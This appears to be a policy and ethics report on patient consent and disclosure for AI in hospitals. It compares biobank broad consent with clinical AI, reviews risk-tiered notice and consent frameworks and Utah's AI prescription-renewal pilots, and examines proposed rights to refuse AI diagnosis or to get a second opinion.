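Hospitals cannot rely on the federal rule on broad consent when they use AI in care. The Code of Federal Regulations' *General requirements for informed consent* (2019) allow broad consent only for storing, maintaining and reusing identifiable information and samples in research. Research that acts on a person's body, such as a drug trial, still requires specific consent. Much clinical AI also affects the body, though only through the decisions it influences.

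### Objections from the biobank debate

Bjørn Hofmann asked in the title of a 2009 paper whether broadening consent meant diluting ethics. If nobody can describe the future studies, the donor cannot know their risks, so it is hard to see how her consent is informed. Defenders of broad consent answer that the relevant risks come from the biobank, and that she can know about those.

*Evaluating models of consent in changing health research environments* accepts this as an account of the risks but argues that it reduces self-determination to avoiding harm. People also care about which purposes they support. Members of the Havasupai, a Native American tribe in Arizona, gave blood to university researchers, and many believed it was for work on diabetes. They later learned that researchers had also used it to study schizophrenia and the tribe's origins. Arizona State University settled with them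 in 2010. Helgesson cites press reports of the case. A strict check on scope might have prevented their complaint, but better data security would not have, because the complaint did not depend on a leak.

Defenders also appeal to self-determination. Some people are happy to give broad consent, and a law against it would stop them from taking part in research on terms they accept. This is a good reason to permit broad consent in biobanks, where anyone who dislikes the terms can stay out.

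Another problem is that consent given once has to last for years. Suppose a healthy 25-year-old gives blood and lets the biobank read her medical records indefinitely. Ten years later, those records include treatment for depression and a sexually transmitted infection. She might now refuse, but nobody asks her, and she may not remember what she signed. UK Biobank's form covers access to participants' health records even after their incapacity or death. One proposed remedy is to let a biobank read new records only for a fixed period, such as five years, and then require it to ask again. If participants refused or couldn't be reached, researchers would lose their newer records but keep the samples and earlier data.

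Annual reports like those Mikkelsen and colleagues propose are a milder remedy than an expiry date. They rely on the donor to notice that her circumstances have changed and to act, whereas an expiry date requires the biobank to act. The expiry date seems the better protection for medical records, because a single new diagnosis can change what is at stake.

There is also a dispute about who should oversee consent. Timothy Caulfield and Jane Kaye argue that neither researchers nor ethics boards are competent to decide alone what research is in the public interest. *Evaluating models of consent* agrees, and concludes the public should help to choose and revise the consent model. A hospital could apply this idea by giving patients seats on the committee that approves its AI.

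In practice, broad consent easily turns into blanket consent. *A Preliminary Study to Explore the Informed Consent Approach* found that people involved in Malaysian biobanking said they used broad consent but described something closer to blanket consent. In *Biobank consent preferences and implications for a mixed consent model*, 12 of 30 Nigerian biomedical researchers considered blanket consent acceptable, and nine preferred broad consent.

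Broad consent forms are often vague. *Analysis of compliance and language use in broad informed consent forms* (Anek, Dukaew and colleagues, 2026) examined 54 forms from international trials with a site in Chiang Mai, Thailand. Nine did not specify the type of future research the donor was agreeing to. The explanation of what broad consent means was among the items most often missing or incomplete, and took up on average 0.6% of the text, or about 13 words in a form of average length. The English versions needed roughly a tenth-grade reading level. An ethics committee had approved these forms, so a hospital that adds a line about AI to its admission form is unlikely to do better without deliberate effort.

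Defenders can reply that these are failures of practice, which better forms and committees would fix. That is true, but the case for broad consent then depends on the institution. *Evaluating models of consent* likewise concludes, more generally, that consent can be less specific the stronger the safeguards are and the better founded the public's trust is.

### How far the comparison with clinical AI holds

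The table compares a typical biobank with a hospital that uses AI in patients' care.

| Question | Biobank | Clinical AI | Effect on the case for a single consent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who bears the risk? | The donor, mainly through leaks and unwelcome uses | The patient, who may get a wrong or late diagnosis or treatment | Weakens it |
| Who benefits? | Mostly future patients | The patient herself, if the tool works, and often the hospital | Strengthens it |
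| Does refusal cost the person care? | No | It may, if the hospital has no good alternative to the tool | Weakens it |
| Is the use known when it occurs? | Yes, but the donor signed long before and may be hard to reach | Yes, and the patient is often present | Weakens it |
| Who reviews each use? | An ethics committee, before the study starts | It depends on the hospital; a clinician may also check each result | Depends on the hospital |
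| Can the person withdraw? | Yes, from future studies | From a scribe, easily; from a background alert, perhaps not at all | Weakens it for some tools |

The benefit to the patient counts in favour of a single consent. Biobank donors help strangers, and their samples can be used in projects they would never have chosen to support. A patient comes to hospital for a diagnosis, and software that helps to make it serves her own purpose. She also has a protection that donors lack when a clinician looks at the output in her case. Some tools, such as a sepsis score that updates through the night, also run too often for staff to ask for consent each time.

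But the difference in risk undermines the main argument for broad consent. Wendler's donors can agree to unknown studies because a committee will keep the risk minimal, and no committee can promise that about software that helps diagnose a stroke. Mikkelsen and colleagues' argument also works only if the risk depends much more on the institution than on the particular use, but in a hospital it depends heavily on both. The same hospital committee can oversee an excellent X-ray reader and a sepsis score that misses half the cases, and a patient would learn little about either tool from a description of the committee.

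Still, the hospital decides whether to test a tool on its own patients, whether to monitor it after an update and whether clinicians have time to disagree with it. These decisions affect a patient's risk from every tool, and she would learn more from a form that explained them than from a list of product names. The argument for broad consent backed by oversight therefore has some force in hospitals, provided that the oversight exists. Donahue points out that many hospitals don't check their predictive models for bias, which is a reason not to assume that it does.

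The difficulty of refusing is a more serious problem, because it bears on whether consent is voluntary. People can turn down a biobank without affecting their medical care, but a patient who turns down a hospital's AI clause may have to find another hospital, or may be too ill to look for one. Under the South County form, patients can withdraw from the scribe without losing their right to care, but clause 10, on AI-assisted diagnostics, contains no such guarantee. The reply that broad consent should be available to those who want it does not help a patient who doesn't want it and has nowhere else to go.

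The argument from unknown uses is much weaker for a hospital than for a biobank. When a donor signs a biobank's consent form, nobody knows what the future studies will be, and by the time they are known, she is hard to reach. A hospital does not know what tools it will acquire later, but it knows which ones it is running when a patient is admitted. It also knows which tool is analysing her scan while she is still in the building. Clause 10's vagueness about future technologies is therefore excusable, but the hospital could name the current ones.

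Cost and fatigue are still reasons to ask patients only once, but they are weaker for hospitals than for biobanks. The average hospital with AI uses it in about nine ways. A separate form for each would be a nuisance, and patients would soon stop reading them. But the hospital could describe all nine on one page and keep it up to date, which would be much harder for a biobank with hundreds of new projects a year.

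### A CT tool that arrives two years later

Suppose a woman signs a hospital's general consent form when she starts treatment for high blood pressure. Two years later the hospital installs triage software that looks for signs of bleeding in head CT scans and moves suspicious scans to the top of the radiologist's list. She then falls, hits her head and has a CT scan. The hospital relies on the form she already signed as consent to use the software on her scan.

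If the form has wording like clause 10, it covers the software, because the software was a future technology when she signed, it supports diagnosis, and a licensed radiologist reads every scan. But the same wording would cover almost any program that a licensed provider supervises, so her signature is very weak evidence that she agreed to this one.

Suppose the form gives broad consent to "software that advises clinicians", subject to approval by a hospital committee. *Legal & ethical compliance when sharing biospecimen* suggests a test for such cases: new research can stay within a broad consent if the administrative framework remains in place and the overall aims and governance do not change. The aim here is still to diagnose the patient. The governance is the same if the committee approved the software and a radiologist still reads every scan. It would change if the hospital let the software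 clear normal scans on its own, or sent the images to a company that previously had no access to them. Either change would call for a new consent.

The word "advises" is more problematic, because the software also determines which scan the radiologist sees next. If it misses this patient's bleed, her scan waits behind the ones it flagged, so the software affects her care before any clinician looks at the scan. The radiologist may eventually diagnose the bleed correctly, but can't undo the delay.

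Mikkelsen and colleagues want reviewers to settle this kind of question separately from whether a product works. If the form had said that software may help to prioritise or interpret scans, it would clearly cover the triage tool. With only the phrase "advises clinicians", the tool is a borderline case. The committee should either change the wording for new patients and inform existing ones, or explain why a reasonable patient would have expected software to set the order in which radiologists read scans.

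Mikkelsen and colleagues make consent depend on regular updates, so if the hospital had told her nothing for two years, her consent would no longer be valid by their standard, even for a tool within its scope. Withdrawing consent would not help her much. If she asked the hospital not to use the software on her scan, the scan would keep its ordinary place in the queue while flagged ones moved ahead of it, and she might wait longer unless a radiologist agreed to read it at once. She may also be too badly hurt to ask.

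Her old signature is therefore enough only if the form described this kind of use, the committee approved the tool, a radiologist still reads every scan and the hospital has kept her informed. Keeping people informed is easier for a hospital than for a biobank, which may not have seen a donor for years. Hospital staff could mention the software in a sentence at the scanner, or afterwards if she was too unwell to listen.

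## The view that some uses need their own notice or consent

Under risk-sorted disclosure, the hospital chooses between consent, notice and neither for each tool, because patients need to be told more about some tools than others. A one-sentence notice at the scanner may be enough for triage software when a radiologist still reads every scan. The same notice would be far too little for a chatbot that treats depression, and a notice about software that assigns beds would waste the patient's attention.

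In the medical journal *JAMA* in 2025, Michelle Mello, a Stanford professor of law and health policy, and her colleagues Danton Char and Sonnet Xu proposed one way to sort the tools. They begin, as Cohen did, with aids that affect treatment but that doctors rarely mention to patients, such as automatic ECG readers and UpToDate, an online summary of medical evidence. But they doubt that AI belongs in the same group. In a passage that Stanford Health Policy's *Ethical Obligations to Inform Patients About Use of AI Tools* (2025) reproduces, they cite surveys suggesting that many patients would think differently about their care if they knew AI had guided it. Under the reasonable-patient test, the use of AI could therefore be material information.

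They don't conclude that hospitals should disclose every AI tool. Patients already struggle with the amount of information they receive when admitted to a hospital, and some might turn down good care because it involved AI.

### The two questions

The hospital first assesses the risk of physical harm. Mello's slide presentation, *Liability and Risk Management for Using AI Tools*, divides this into the risk that the tool poses, the likelihood that its errors will reach patients and the severity of the possible harm. The likelihood depends on human checking, so the hospital rates the risk that remains after the check. A program that often misreads X-rays could still score low on risk if radiologists reliably catch its mistakes.

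The other question is whether the patient can act on the information. She may be able to refuse the tool, or accept it and take steps to protect herself. Stanford Law School's *Consent All the Way Down*, a critical commentary on the framework, quotes the example of a nursing summary written by AI. A daughter who knows that AI wrote it may check her mother's online record for errors and omissions and alert the incoming nurse.

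The two answers together determine what the hospital should do.

| Remaining risk | The patient can do little with the information | The patient can refuse the tool or protect herself |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Neither notice nor consent | Notice |
| High | Notice | Consent |

Telling a patient about a low-risk tool has a practical purpose, because she can use the information. It is harder to explain why a hospital should tell her about a high-risk tool that she can neither refuse nor guard against. The hospital can't sensibly ask for her consent, since a refusal would change nothing, but it seems wrong to hide a serious risk from her. So the reason for telling her must be something other than her ability to act on the information.

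### What notice is for

In *Patient Consent and The Right to Notice and Explanation of AI Systems*, Hurley, Lang and Kostick-Quenet (2025) examined the principle in the US government's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights that people should receive notice and an explanation of AI that affects them. They found it unclear what this right was meant to achieve in healthcare, and proposed three purposes: to notify patients about their care, to educate them and promote trust, and to meet the standards for informed consent.

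These purposes require different things of a hospital. A line on its website might be enough to notify patients, but educating them takes an explanation they can follow, and informed consent also requires a choice. Telling patients about a tool they cannot avoid can notify and educate them, but it cannot secure their informed consent. A hospital that posts a general statement about AI and then treats its patients as having consented has confused notification with consent.

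Rodriguez's (2026) proposal in the *Michigan Law Review*, *Algorithmic Medicine and the Duty to Disclose*, is mainly about the first purpose. Rodriguez imagines a patient whose trusted doctor tells her that an MRI scan found no tumour. Weeks later, she discovers that an algorithm had ruled out the cancer. Rodriguez argues that patients have a right to know who, or what, exercised authority over their care. Under the proposed Algorithmic Disclosure Rule, they would receive an acknowledgment whenever AI goes from being a background tool to a "meaningful participant" in a diagnosis or treatment decision. They would not get a veto, a technical explanation or the right to a human-only alternative.

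The legal argument is that courts have already treated the question of who makes a medical judgement as relevant to consent. They have done so when one surgeon replaces another, when trainees take part and when a hospital sends a scan elsewhere for reading. Cohen drew a similar lesson from *Perna v. Pirozzi*, but applied it to software that effectively determines the doctor's decision. Rodriguez would require disclosure at a lower threshold, and counts software that reorders a radiologist's worklist among the systems that shape diagnoses without patients' knowledge. The CT triage tool would probably qualify.

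The rule fits awkwardly with *Canterbury*, which Rodriguez relies on, because a patient without a veto has no decision to make about the AI itself. The information could still help her decide whether to seek a second opinion or have her next scan elsewhere, but the rule is easier to defend as a duty of honesty than as a form of informed consent. It would also be hard to apply in borderline cases, because a radiologist who glances at the software's marks may not know how much they influenced the reading.

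### Other ways to sort the tools

Rose and Shapiro (2024), in *An Ethically Supported Framework for Determining Patient Notification and Informed Consent Practices*, had already proposed the same three outcomes as Mello and colleagues, but with five criteria:

- how autonomous the AI is
- how far it departs from standard practice
- whether it deals directly with patients
- how much clinical risk it introduces
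- how much administrative work notice or consent would create.

The framework is mainly for hospital administrators and includes a scoring system, according to Ohio University's *Heritage College of Osteopathic Medicine researcher tackles ethics of AI* (2024). Rose told the journalist Stacey Kusterbeck that patients should give formal consent in advance if a tool makes decisions separately from clinicians, or if it suggests a significant change to their treatment. If nothing in their care changes, the hospital may not need to tell them.

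The two frameworks differ most over the AI tool's autonomy. For Mello and colleagues, human oversight matters because it catches errors, so a very accurate tool that works alone could in principle score low on risk. Rose and Shapiro count autonomy as a reason for consent in itself, but they have no criterion for whether the patient can use the information, which is half of the *JAMA* framework.

Their inclusion of administrative work is more doubtful. Rose says that long consent discussions can interfere with care and leave patients confused and anxious. That is a good reason to keep a disclosure short, but not to move a risky tool out of the consent category, because the length of the form doesn't change how dangerous the tool is.

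Stein, Udaiyar and colleagues (2026), in *Patient expectations for artificial intelligence transparency and agency*, add a step between notice and consent, called assent. The patient hears that the hospital would like to use a tool and says yes or no, without a full discussion of risks, benefits and alternatives. Clinicians already ask for assent before a physical examination or when they insert an intravenous line. Stein and colleagues also drop the "neither" category, so even a low-risk tool gets a written disclosure, perhaps on a website, for any patient who wants to read it.

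For a tool of intermediate risk, they ask what would happen if the patient refused. If refusal is harmless, assent is enough. If refusal could make her worse off, she needs a full discussion, because she should know what she is giving up. The *JAMA* framework's two questions don't directly address the harm that refusal could cause.

Stein and colleagues developed their tiers after interviewing 20 members of patient advisory councils at one American health network. Nearly all were white and most had degrees, so the interviews are weak evidence that patients in general want these tiers. But the reasoning about harmful refusals doesn't depend on the interviews.

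### The framework applied to six tools

Two of the table's placements come from Mello and colleagues. They recommend notice for AI-drafted messages, and Mello's slides credit the *JAMA* article with a sample consent for an ambient scribe. The other four placements and all the descriptions of risk are this report's inferences from their two questions, which they might answer differently.

| Tool | Remaining risk of physical harm | What the patient can do | Result | Who placed it |
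|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis alert | High if nurses depend on it, lower if they also screen patients themselves | Very little | Notice, or neither if nurses also screen | Inferred |
| AI-assisted mammogram reading | Fairly low if a radiologist reads every image | Ask for a reading without AI, if the clinic offers one | Notice | Inferred |
| Ambient scribe | Fairly low if the doctor corrects the note | Refuse it | Consent | Mello, Char and Xu |
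| AI-drafted message | Fairly low if the doctor checks the draft | Question advice that looks odd | Notice | Mello, Char and Xu |
| Mental health chatbot | High if it works without a therapist | Refuse it or ask for a therapist | Consent | Inferred |
| Autonomous prescribing | Depends on the drug and the stage of review | Go to a doctor instead | Notice or consent | Inferred |

A teaching case in Mello's slides illustrates why the sepsis alert is hard to classify. A hospital's software scans 60 factors in each patient's record every 15 minutes and alerts the nurse when the predicted risk of sepsis reaches 25%. Mr Park, who has just had surgery, has unusual vital signs for other reasons, and no alert comes. By the time his nurse notices him deteriorating, he is severely septic, and he dies despite treatment.

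Mello uses the case to ask who is liable, but it also bears on how much a human check protects patients. A nurse can judge whether an alert is right, but she gets no alert when the software misses a case. Before the hospital bought the software, its nurses screened every patient at the start of each shift, using observation and a simpler, less accurate calculator. If they still do, they might find cases that the software misses. If they have stopped, the remaining risk is much higher, even though a nurse responds to every alert.

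Spector-Bagdady and London point out that patients and clinicians usually cannot opt out of an automated sepsis warning. A family could watch for fever or confusion, but this requires knowing the signs of sepsis rather than the name of the software. Written notice on the ward therefore seems enough.

A woman who books a routine mammogram is in a better position, since she usually has time to ask questions and can compare clinics. If a radiologist reads every image with the software's help, notifying her is the natural choice. If the clinic let the software clear normal images alone, the remaining risk would rise and the clinic should ask for her consent. Because the same product could belong in either category, a hospital has to sort AI by use rather than by product.

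**Ambient scribe.** Consent for a scribe is easier to justify when privacy counts as well as physical harm. The framework's first question leaves privacy out, and on physical harm alone, notice might seem enough because the doctor approves the note. Stein and colleagues place scribes under assent because the tool records sensitive conversations and a mistake in the note can affect later care. They also observe that refusing a scribe adds no risk, since the doctor can write the note instead. Asking patients for a brief yes or no therefore seems proportionate, and Cleveland Clinic already requires verbal consent, which is close to that.

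**AI-drafted message.** A notice on an AI-drafted message can be useful even to a patient who knows no medicine, because she can tell when the message mentions a drug she doesn't take. Becker's Hospital Review's *Should health systems disclose when they're using AI?* reports the wording at UC San Diego Health: "Part of this message was generated automatically and was reviewed and edited by", followed by the doctor's name. Members of the hospital's AI committee had debated whether they needed a notice, since doctors use other shortcuts and hearing about this one might worry patients. The wording is short and names someone responsible, but it doesn't mention AI and would be inaccurate if the doctor sent the draft unchanged.

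Whether a mental health chatbot needs its own notice or consent depends on whether a clinician also sees the patient. Spector-Bagdady and London give the example of a depression screener that a patient can choose to use before a therapy appointment. Her therapist will see her anyway and has a chance to correct a wrong result. If a chatbot provides the therapy, there may be no other person who knows that she is suicidal, and an error could be fatal.

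She can refuse it, so both of the framework's questions point to consent. Stein and colleagues describe a chatbot that has been shown to make psychotherapy for major depression more effective, and note that a patient who declines it may be worse off. The consent discussion should cover that possibility along with the risks of the software.

### Autonomous prescribing in Utah

Mello and colleagues limited their framework to tools with human oversight because "use of autonomous AI in health care is rare". In January 2026, the Utah Department of Commerce's *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* (2026) announced the country's first state-approved programme to let AI take part in decisions about renewing prescriptions. The Associated Press's *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reported that state and federal laws technically don't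 allow AI to do this, but Utah officials had waived the requirements and the FDA had signalled it did not plan to intervene.

The system, from the company Doctronic, covers 192 drugs for chronic conditions such as hypertension, diabetes and depression. *The Chatbot Will See You Now*, by the law firm Dinsmore, describes how a renewal works. The system confirms the patient's identity and that she is in Utah. A chatbot asks about her symptoms, side effects, other medicines and any change in her health, and whether she has been taking the drug as directed. The software looks for drug interactions and other warning signs, and refers any problem to a clinician. Otherwise it sends the prescription straight to her pharmacy, and she pays $4. The system can't issue new prescriptions, change treatment plans or handle controlled drugs.

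Doctors step back from reviewing the AI's output in stages. According to Stanford Health Policy's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program*, which summarises a commentary by Mello, they review the output for the first 250 patients in real time and for the next 1,000 afterwards. Dinsmore instead says they check the first 250 renewals in each drug class, which would mean much more human review.

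About three months after the launch, the pilot was still in its first phase, and a licensed practitioner had to authorise every request. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* stated that nobody had reported a serious safety incident to the state, but that outside testers had found possible weaknesses when users deliberately tried to misuse the system. This record is mildly reassuring, but it is poor evidence of how the AI will perform alone, because a clinician had to approve every decision. In July, Constantin (2026) reported in *Utah's AI prescription pilot alarms its medical board* that the state's medical board wanted the pilot halted.

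By October the state had several such pilots. *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* (Bruce, 2026) covers four, from Doctronic, Legion, Nolla and August. Nolla's pilot goes further than Doctronic's because its AI can issue new prescriptions, although only for acne and from a short list of topical treatments. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026) describes another staged review, in which a physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews decisions after they are made up to the 500th patient, and then checks a weekly sample.

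The staging affects what patients need to know. Nolla's 50th patient receives a prescription that a physician has already approved. The 300th may start using the cream before a physician reviews the decision, and a physician may never review the decision for the 800th. A consent form saying that a physician approves each prescription before the patient receives it would be accurate for the 50th patient but would mislead the other two, so the company has to change the wording whenever the review changes.

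The *JAMA* framework would probably treat the two kinds of prescription differently once doctors stop checking each one. Patients can see a doctor instead in both cases, although Mello notes that the renewal pilot exists partly because doctors are scarce in rural areas. The framework would probably require notice for an acne cream, since a mistake is unlikely to cause serious harm, and consent for a diabetes drug, since a mistake could be dangerous.

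By Rose and Shapiro's reasoning, both would require consent, because the AI makes the decision in both. This seems the better answer even for the cream. A patient who believes that a doctor prescribed it is mistaken about who is treating her, and asking her permission takes little effort when she has come to the company for this service.

Doctronic must tell patients that they are interacting with AI, but that notice alone doesn't tell them whether a doctor will review the renewal. In a separate pilot for psychiatric drugs, patients can request human review at any point, according to TechRepublic's *Utah Lets an AI Chatbot Renew Some Psychiatric Prescriptions in New Pilot*. The AI must also escalate any case with warning signs such as self-harm, mania or worsening symptoms. The right to human review makes notice much more useful, provided the company mentions it at the start.

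Nolla's contract with the state, Utah Department of Commerce's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), requires the company to label advertisements clearly and disclose any commercial tie behind a product it recommends. It also bars Nolla from using its terms of service to disclaim liability for physical, medical or legal harm from the AI's output, and the state reviews those terms before launch. Mello had raised the concern that Doctronic's terms disclaimed liability for harm. The ban on disclaimers lets patients consent to an AI prescription without giving up a claim against the company if the prescription harms them.

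### Objections to the framework

Stanford Law School's commentary makes three main criticisms of the *JAMA* framework, the first of which concerns human checking. Mello and colleagues let a hospital use a tool without telling patients when clinicians will catch its errors, yet they acknowledge that heavy workloads, automation bias and unfamiliarity with a tool's weaknesses can all undermine the check. Some tools in the "neither" category, which requires no notice or consent, therefore don't belong there, and according to the commentary the framework gives no way to identify them.

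The framework can accommodate this criticism because it already includes the likelihood that errors will reach patients. The hospital needs evidence to estimate that likelihood. It could, for example, insert known errors into test cases and count how many its clinicians catch. Until it has such evidence, it should rate the remaining risk as if nobody were checking. Stein and colleagues similarly require consent for tools that are highly prone to automation bias, as they do for fully autonomous ones, because clinicians may oversee such tools in name only.

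The second criticism is that the framework puts too much of a burden on patients. Mello and colleagues argue against wide disclosure because patients are overloaded, but they justify notice by imagining a daughter who checks a nursing summary for errors. She would need time, access to the record and enough medical knowledge to recognise a mistake. The commentary adds that agency is a matter of degree, while the framework treats patients as either having it or lacking it.

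This is partly right. Few relatives could spot a subtle error in a summary of blood results. But a daughter may know better than the nurse that her mother is allergic to penicillin, and she needs no medical training to notice that a summary omits it. The two claims about patients are also less contradictory than the commentary suggests, because a hospital that gives fewer notices leaves patients more time to read each one. To make the framework more exact, a hospital should ask what particular error a patient could catch or what choice she could make, rather than whether she has agency. If it can't name one, the notice may still be a courtesy, but the hospital shouldn't count it as a safety measure.

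The commentary acknowledges that researchers have barely measured whether patients understand AI disclosure forms or how often they opt out. Its comparison with online privacy policies, which few people read and fewer can act on, is a reason for concern, but it doesn't show that a one-sentence notice from a nurse would be just as ineffective.

The third criticism is the most serious. Hospitals rate the risk of their own tools, often without the staff or data to do it well. Rating a tool as low-risk also saves them work, because a tool that needs neither notice nor consent requires no forms, conversations or opt-outs. Careless ratings would therefore tend to leave patients uninformed. The commentary cites a 2025 survey by the CHIME Foundation in which only 8% of healthcare organisations were very confident that they could identify emerging AI risks, and little more than half required formal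 approval before introducing AI.

Better definitions can't remove this incentive, because the hospital would apply those too. Mello and colleagues offer a partial safeguard. The Greenwall Foundation's *Navigating AI in Health Care* reports that they want hospitals to be open about their use of AI in general, and to involve patients in governing it, even when they don't have to tell patients at the point of care. On that reading, "neither" does not mean secrecy, and the commentary is too harsh when it calls the framework "a permission structure for opacity". But a hospital that doesn't rate its AI uses properly may not be properly open about them either.

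A hospital could adopt Stein and colleagues' minimum of written disclosure for every tool, so that patients are told even about tools with low ratings. It could also publish each rating with its reasons, to let patients, staff and journalists challenge implausible ones. Neither change guarantees that anyone competent has examined the tool. The commentary proposes giving that job to an intermediary acting for patients, though it notes that such bodies don't yet exist in healthcare. A rule requiring outside review would have to come from somewhere other than the framework.

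Mello and colleagues also argue that disclosure may lead patients to reject better care, citing evidence that patients rate AI-drafted messages lower once they know AI drafted them. The commentary accepts this for the tools that researchers have studied but objects to using it as a general reason not to disclose. That objection seems fair, because a hospital that wants to withhold information to prevent harm should have evidence about the tool in question.

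### What a short disclosure could say

Mello's slides list six things a disclosure should cover:

1. that the hospital is using an AI tool
2. what the tool does
3. roughly how it works, including the clinician's role
4. why the hospital believes it improves care
5. how the hospital monitors its performance, including in different groups of patients
6. what choice the patient has, if any.

Reading all six aloud for each tool would soon tire everyone. Li, Yi and colleagues (2025), in *Reducing misdiagnosis in AI-driven medical diagnostics*, suggest giving the information in layers. The clinician begins with one sentence, followed by a 30-second "AI Fact Label" in plain language that covers the tool's purpose, its main limitations and any group for whom it works less well. Patients who want more can follow a link. The clinician then asks the patient to explain in their own words what the AI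 adds and where it falls short. Li and colleagues estimate that the whole exchange would take 60 to 90 seconds, but they report no trial of the proposed procedure.

Their suggested opening says that AI will assist the clinician and that a human remains responsible. This is true of almost any tool, so it tells the patient very little about the one being used. *Preventive governance for patient‐centred medical AI* sets a better standard, under which a disclosure should describe what the AI does in the patient's care and which decisions stay under human control. The scripts below are meant to meet that standard for a clinic that offers mammograms and a prescription service whose doctors no longer check every renewal. Both providers and all details are invented.

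| Layer | Mammogram reading | Autonomous prescription renewal |
|---|---|---|
| One sentence | "Software will mark possible problems on your mammogram, and a radiologist will read every image and make the diagnosis." | "An AI system, not a doctor, will decide whether to renew your prescription today." |
| Thirty seconds | "We use it because our radiologists found more cancers with it when we tested it here. It can miss cancers and mark harmless spots, and it works less well in dense breasts. You can ask for a reading without it." | "It will ask about your symptoms, side effects and other medicines, and send anything unusual to a doctor. Doctors check a sample of renewals later, but may never see yours. You can ask for a doctor to decide instead." |
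| On request | The product and version, its error rates by age and breast density, and who can see the images | The error rate for this type of drug, how doctors choose the sample, and whom to contact if something goes wrong |

The prescription service should ask for a clear yes after the 30-second explanation. The mammogram clinic can give its explanation as notice, as long as it honours a request for a reading without AI. Li and colleagues would offer every patient a human-only alternative without penalty, but a hospital can't promise that for a sepsis alert that runs on the whole ward. The hospital should instead give notice that the software runs for everyone and explain how to call a nurse if the patient seems worse. In an emergency, staff can explain afterwards and record that they delayed the explanation.

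The sentence about testing may be the hardest to write, because a clinic that has never tried the software on its own patients can't truthfully say that it worked there. The clinic could cite the manufacturer's trials, but it should tell patients that those results come from other hospitals.

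## The view that patients should choose which AI uses they accept

Some ethicists would let patients decide which AI tools they may refuse. When a hospital sorts its own tools by risk, it makes that decision for them. Under the ethicists' approach, a patient could agree to have software read her X-rays but refuse to have a chatbot treat her depression. She could state her choice when she registers, and the hospital would have to respect it.

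### The right to refuse AI

The ethicists Thomas Ploug and Søren Holm proposed in 2020 that patients have a right to refuse diagnosis and treatment planning by AI. Hatherley distinguishes a weak form of this right, which covers only diagnoses and plans that AI produces by itself, from a strong form, which covers any in which AI plays a part. The weak form would let a patient refuse IDx-DR, which screens retinas without a clinician, but not the software that marks shadows on her chest X-ray for a radiologist. Most hospital AI advises clinicians, so only the strong form would give patients much say over it.

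The weak form is fairly easy to defend, because a patient who invokes it asks only that a clinician make the decision. *A health-conformant reading of the GDPR's right*, a legal article on European data protection law, argues that patients currently lack a right not to be subject to automated medical decisions, and that such a right would reduce some of the threats automation poses.

Ploug and Holm defend the strong form partly by appealing to a patient's right to act on "rational concerns about the future". A concern is rational if the patient can explain consistently how society might end up in a bad state, and her explanation fits the scientific evidence and the reasonable judgement of informed people. She might fear that a few companies will monopolise diagnosis, or that AI systems will gain control of important institutions. She could then refuse an accurate tool because of how its spread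 might affect medicine.

Hatherley replies that this right is implausibly broad. People have long had rational concerns about managed care, in which American insurers hold down costs by limiting the treatments and doctors they pay for. Some of these overlap with concerns about AI, yet patients have no right to refuse managed care.

Hatherley also objects that the strong right would be expensive to honour. Once machine learning is part of basic equipment such as X-ray, MRI and ECG machines, a hospital would have to run parallel systems, with and without AI, and pay for them with money it could have spent on other care. Ploug and Holm had suggested that in such cases the right could be reduced to a demand for less AI. Hatherley replies that this concession severely weakens the reason for having the right.

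The managed-care comparison defeats the argument from rational concerns, but Ploug and Holm had other arguments, including ones based on the bias and opacity of AI systems. A patient's ordinary right to refuse treatment doesn't depend on rational concerns either, since she can decline a scan for any reason or none. But she can't insist that the hospital read the scan without its software, so the strong right is really a claim to an alternative. This makes the cost of parallel systems the more serious objection.

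### From refusal to a second opinion

Ploug and Holm (2023) had already narrowed the right before Hatherley's paper appeared. In *The right to a second opinion on Artificial Intelligence diagnosis*, they describe it as a right to have a physician make the diagnosis and treatment plan, not a right to avoid AI equipment altogether. A patient could then have an MRI scan on a machine with built-in AI, as long as a doctor interpreted the images unaided. This answers the part of the objection about equipment but not the part about staffing, because a clinic that has replaced one of its radiologists with software would still have to find a radiologist for the patient.

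Ploug and Holm now think refusal is a poor way for patients to protect themselves. A patient who refuses avoids a biased or inaccurate tool but does nothing to correct its errors, and loses whatever benefit it offers. As the benefits grow, more people will give up this protection to get them, much as people click through consent requests to reach the content behind them.

Ploug and Holm propose a right to a second opinion instead. If software finds no cancer on a patient's scan, she could have the scan assessed again by a doctor or another AI system. The second system would have to be substantially independent of the first, because a model that does not change will repeat its mistake whenever it receives the same data. To use the right, she would need to know what data the first system used, how it might be biased, how well it performs and how it shares the work with clinicians. They also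 want patients to be able to choose a diagnosis by AI alone if it is likely to be more accurate.

The proposal suits patients who worry about errors better than those who object to AI on principle, since a second AI opinion involves more AI. Two systems trained on similar data may also make the same errors. Patients can usually get second opinions only when care is not urgent, although Ploug and Holm argue that the case for one is strong in acute care, where time pressure makes automation bias more likely.

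Neither author has dropped the original right. Holm (2024), in slides for a talk in Basel, lists a right to refuse AI or receive "human only" care alongside the right to a second opinion. In 2025 Ploug, Holm and three colleagues called for patients' rights to an explanation, to give or withdraw consent, to a second opinion, and to refuse diagnosis or screening based on publicly available data without their consent. According to the Royal Society of Medicine's *The need for patient rights in AI-driven healthcare*, Ploug's reason is that patients have different values about accuracy, bias and the role of AI. A regulator could therefore approve a tool that some patients would reasonably reject. That is a good argument for asking patients what they want, but it doesn't address the cost of running parallel systems.

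### How donors choose in a biobank

Some biobanks already let people accept certain uses and refuse others, and their methods show what a hospital would have to build.

Under tiered consent, staff divide the possible uses of donated samples into packages, and the donor ticks those she accepts. When researchers apply for samples, staff work out which package the study belongs to and release only samples from donors who ticked that package. Patients can choose which results to hear about in the same way. *Whole genome sequencing in (recurrent) glioblastoma*, an article on genetic testing in brain cancer, gives the example of unexpected findings. A patient can ask to hear about genetic risks that doctors can treat or prevent without agreeing to hear about those they can't.

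Meta-consent, which Ploug and Holm also devised, adds a step. The donor chooses in advance how the biobank should ask her about each area of research, and when a study arrives, the biobank looks up her instruction and either uses the sample or contacts her first. Barnes, Aboy and colleagues (2024), in *Enabling Demonstrated Consent for Biobanking with Blockchain and Generative AI*, say that she consents to future requests and not to the research itself.

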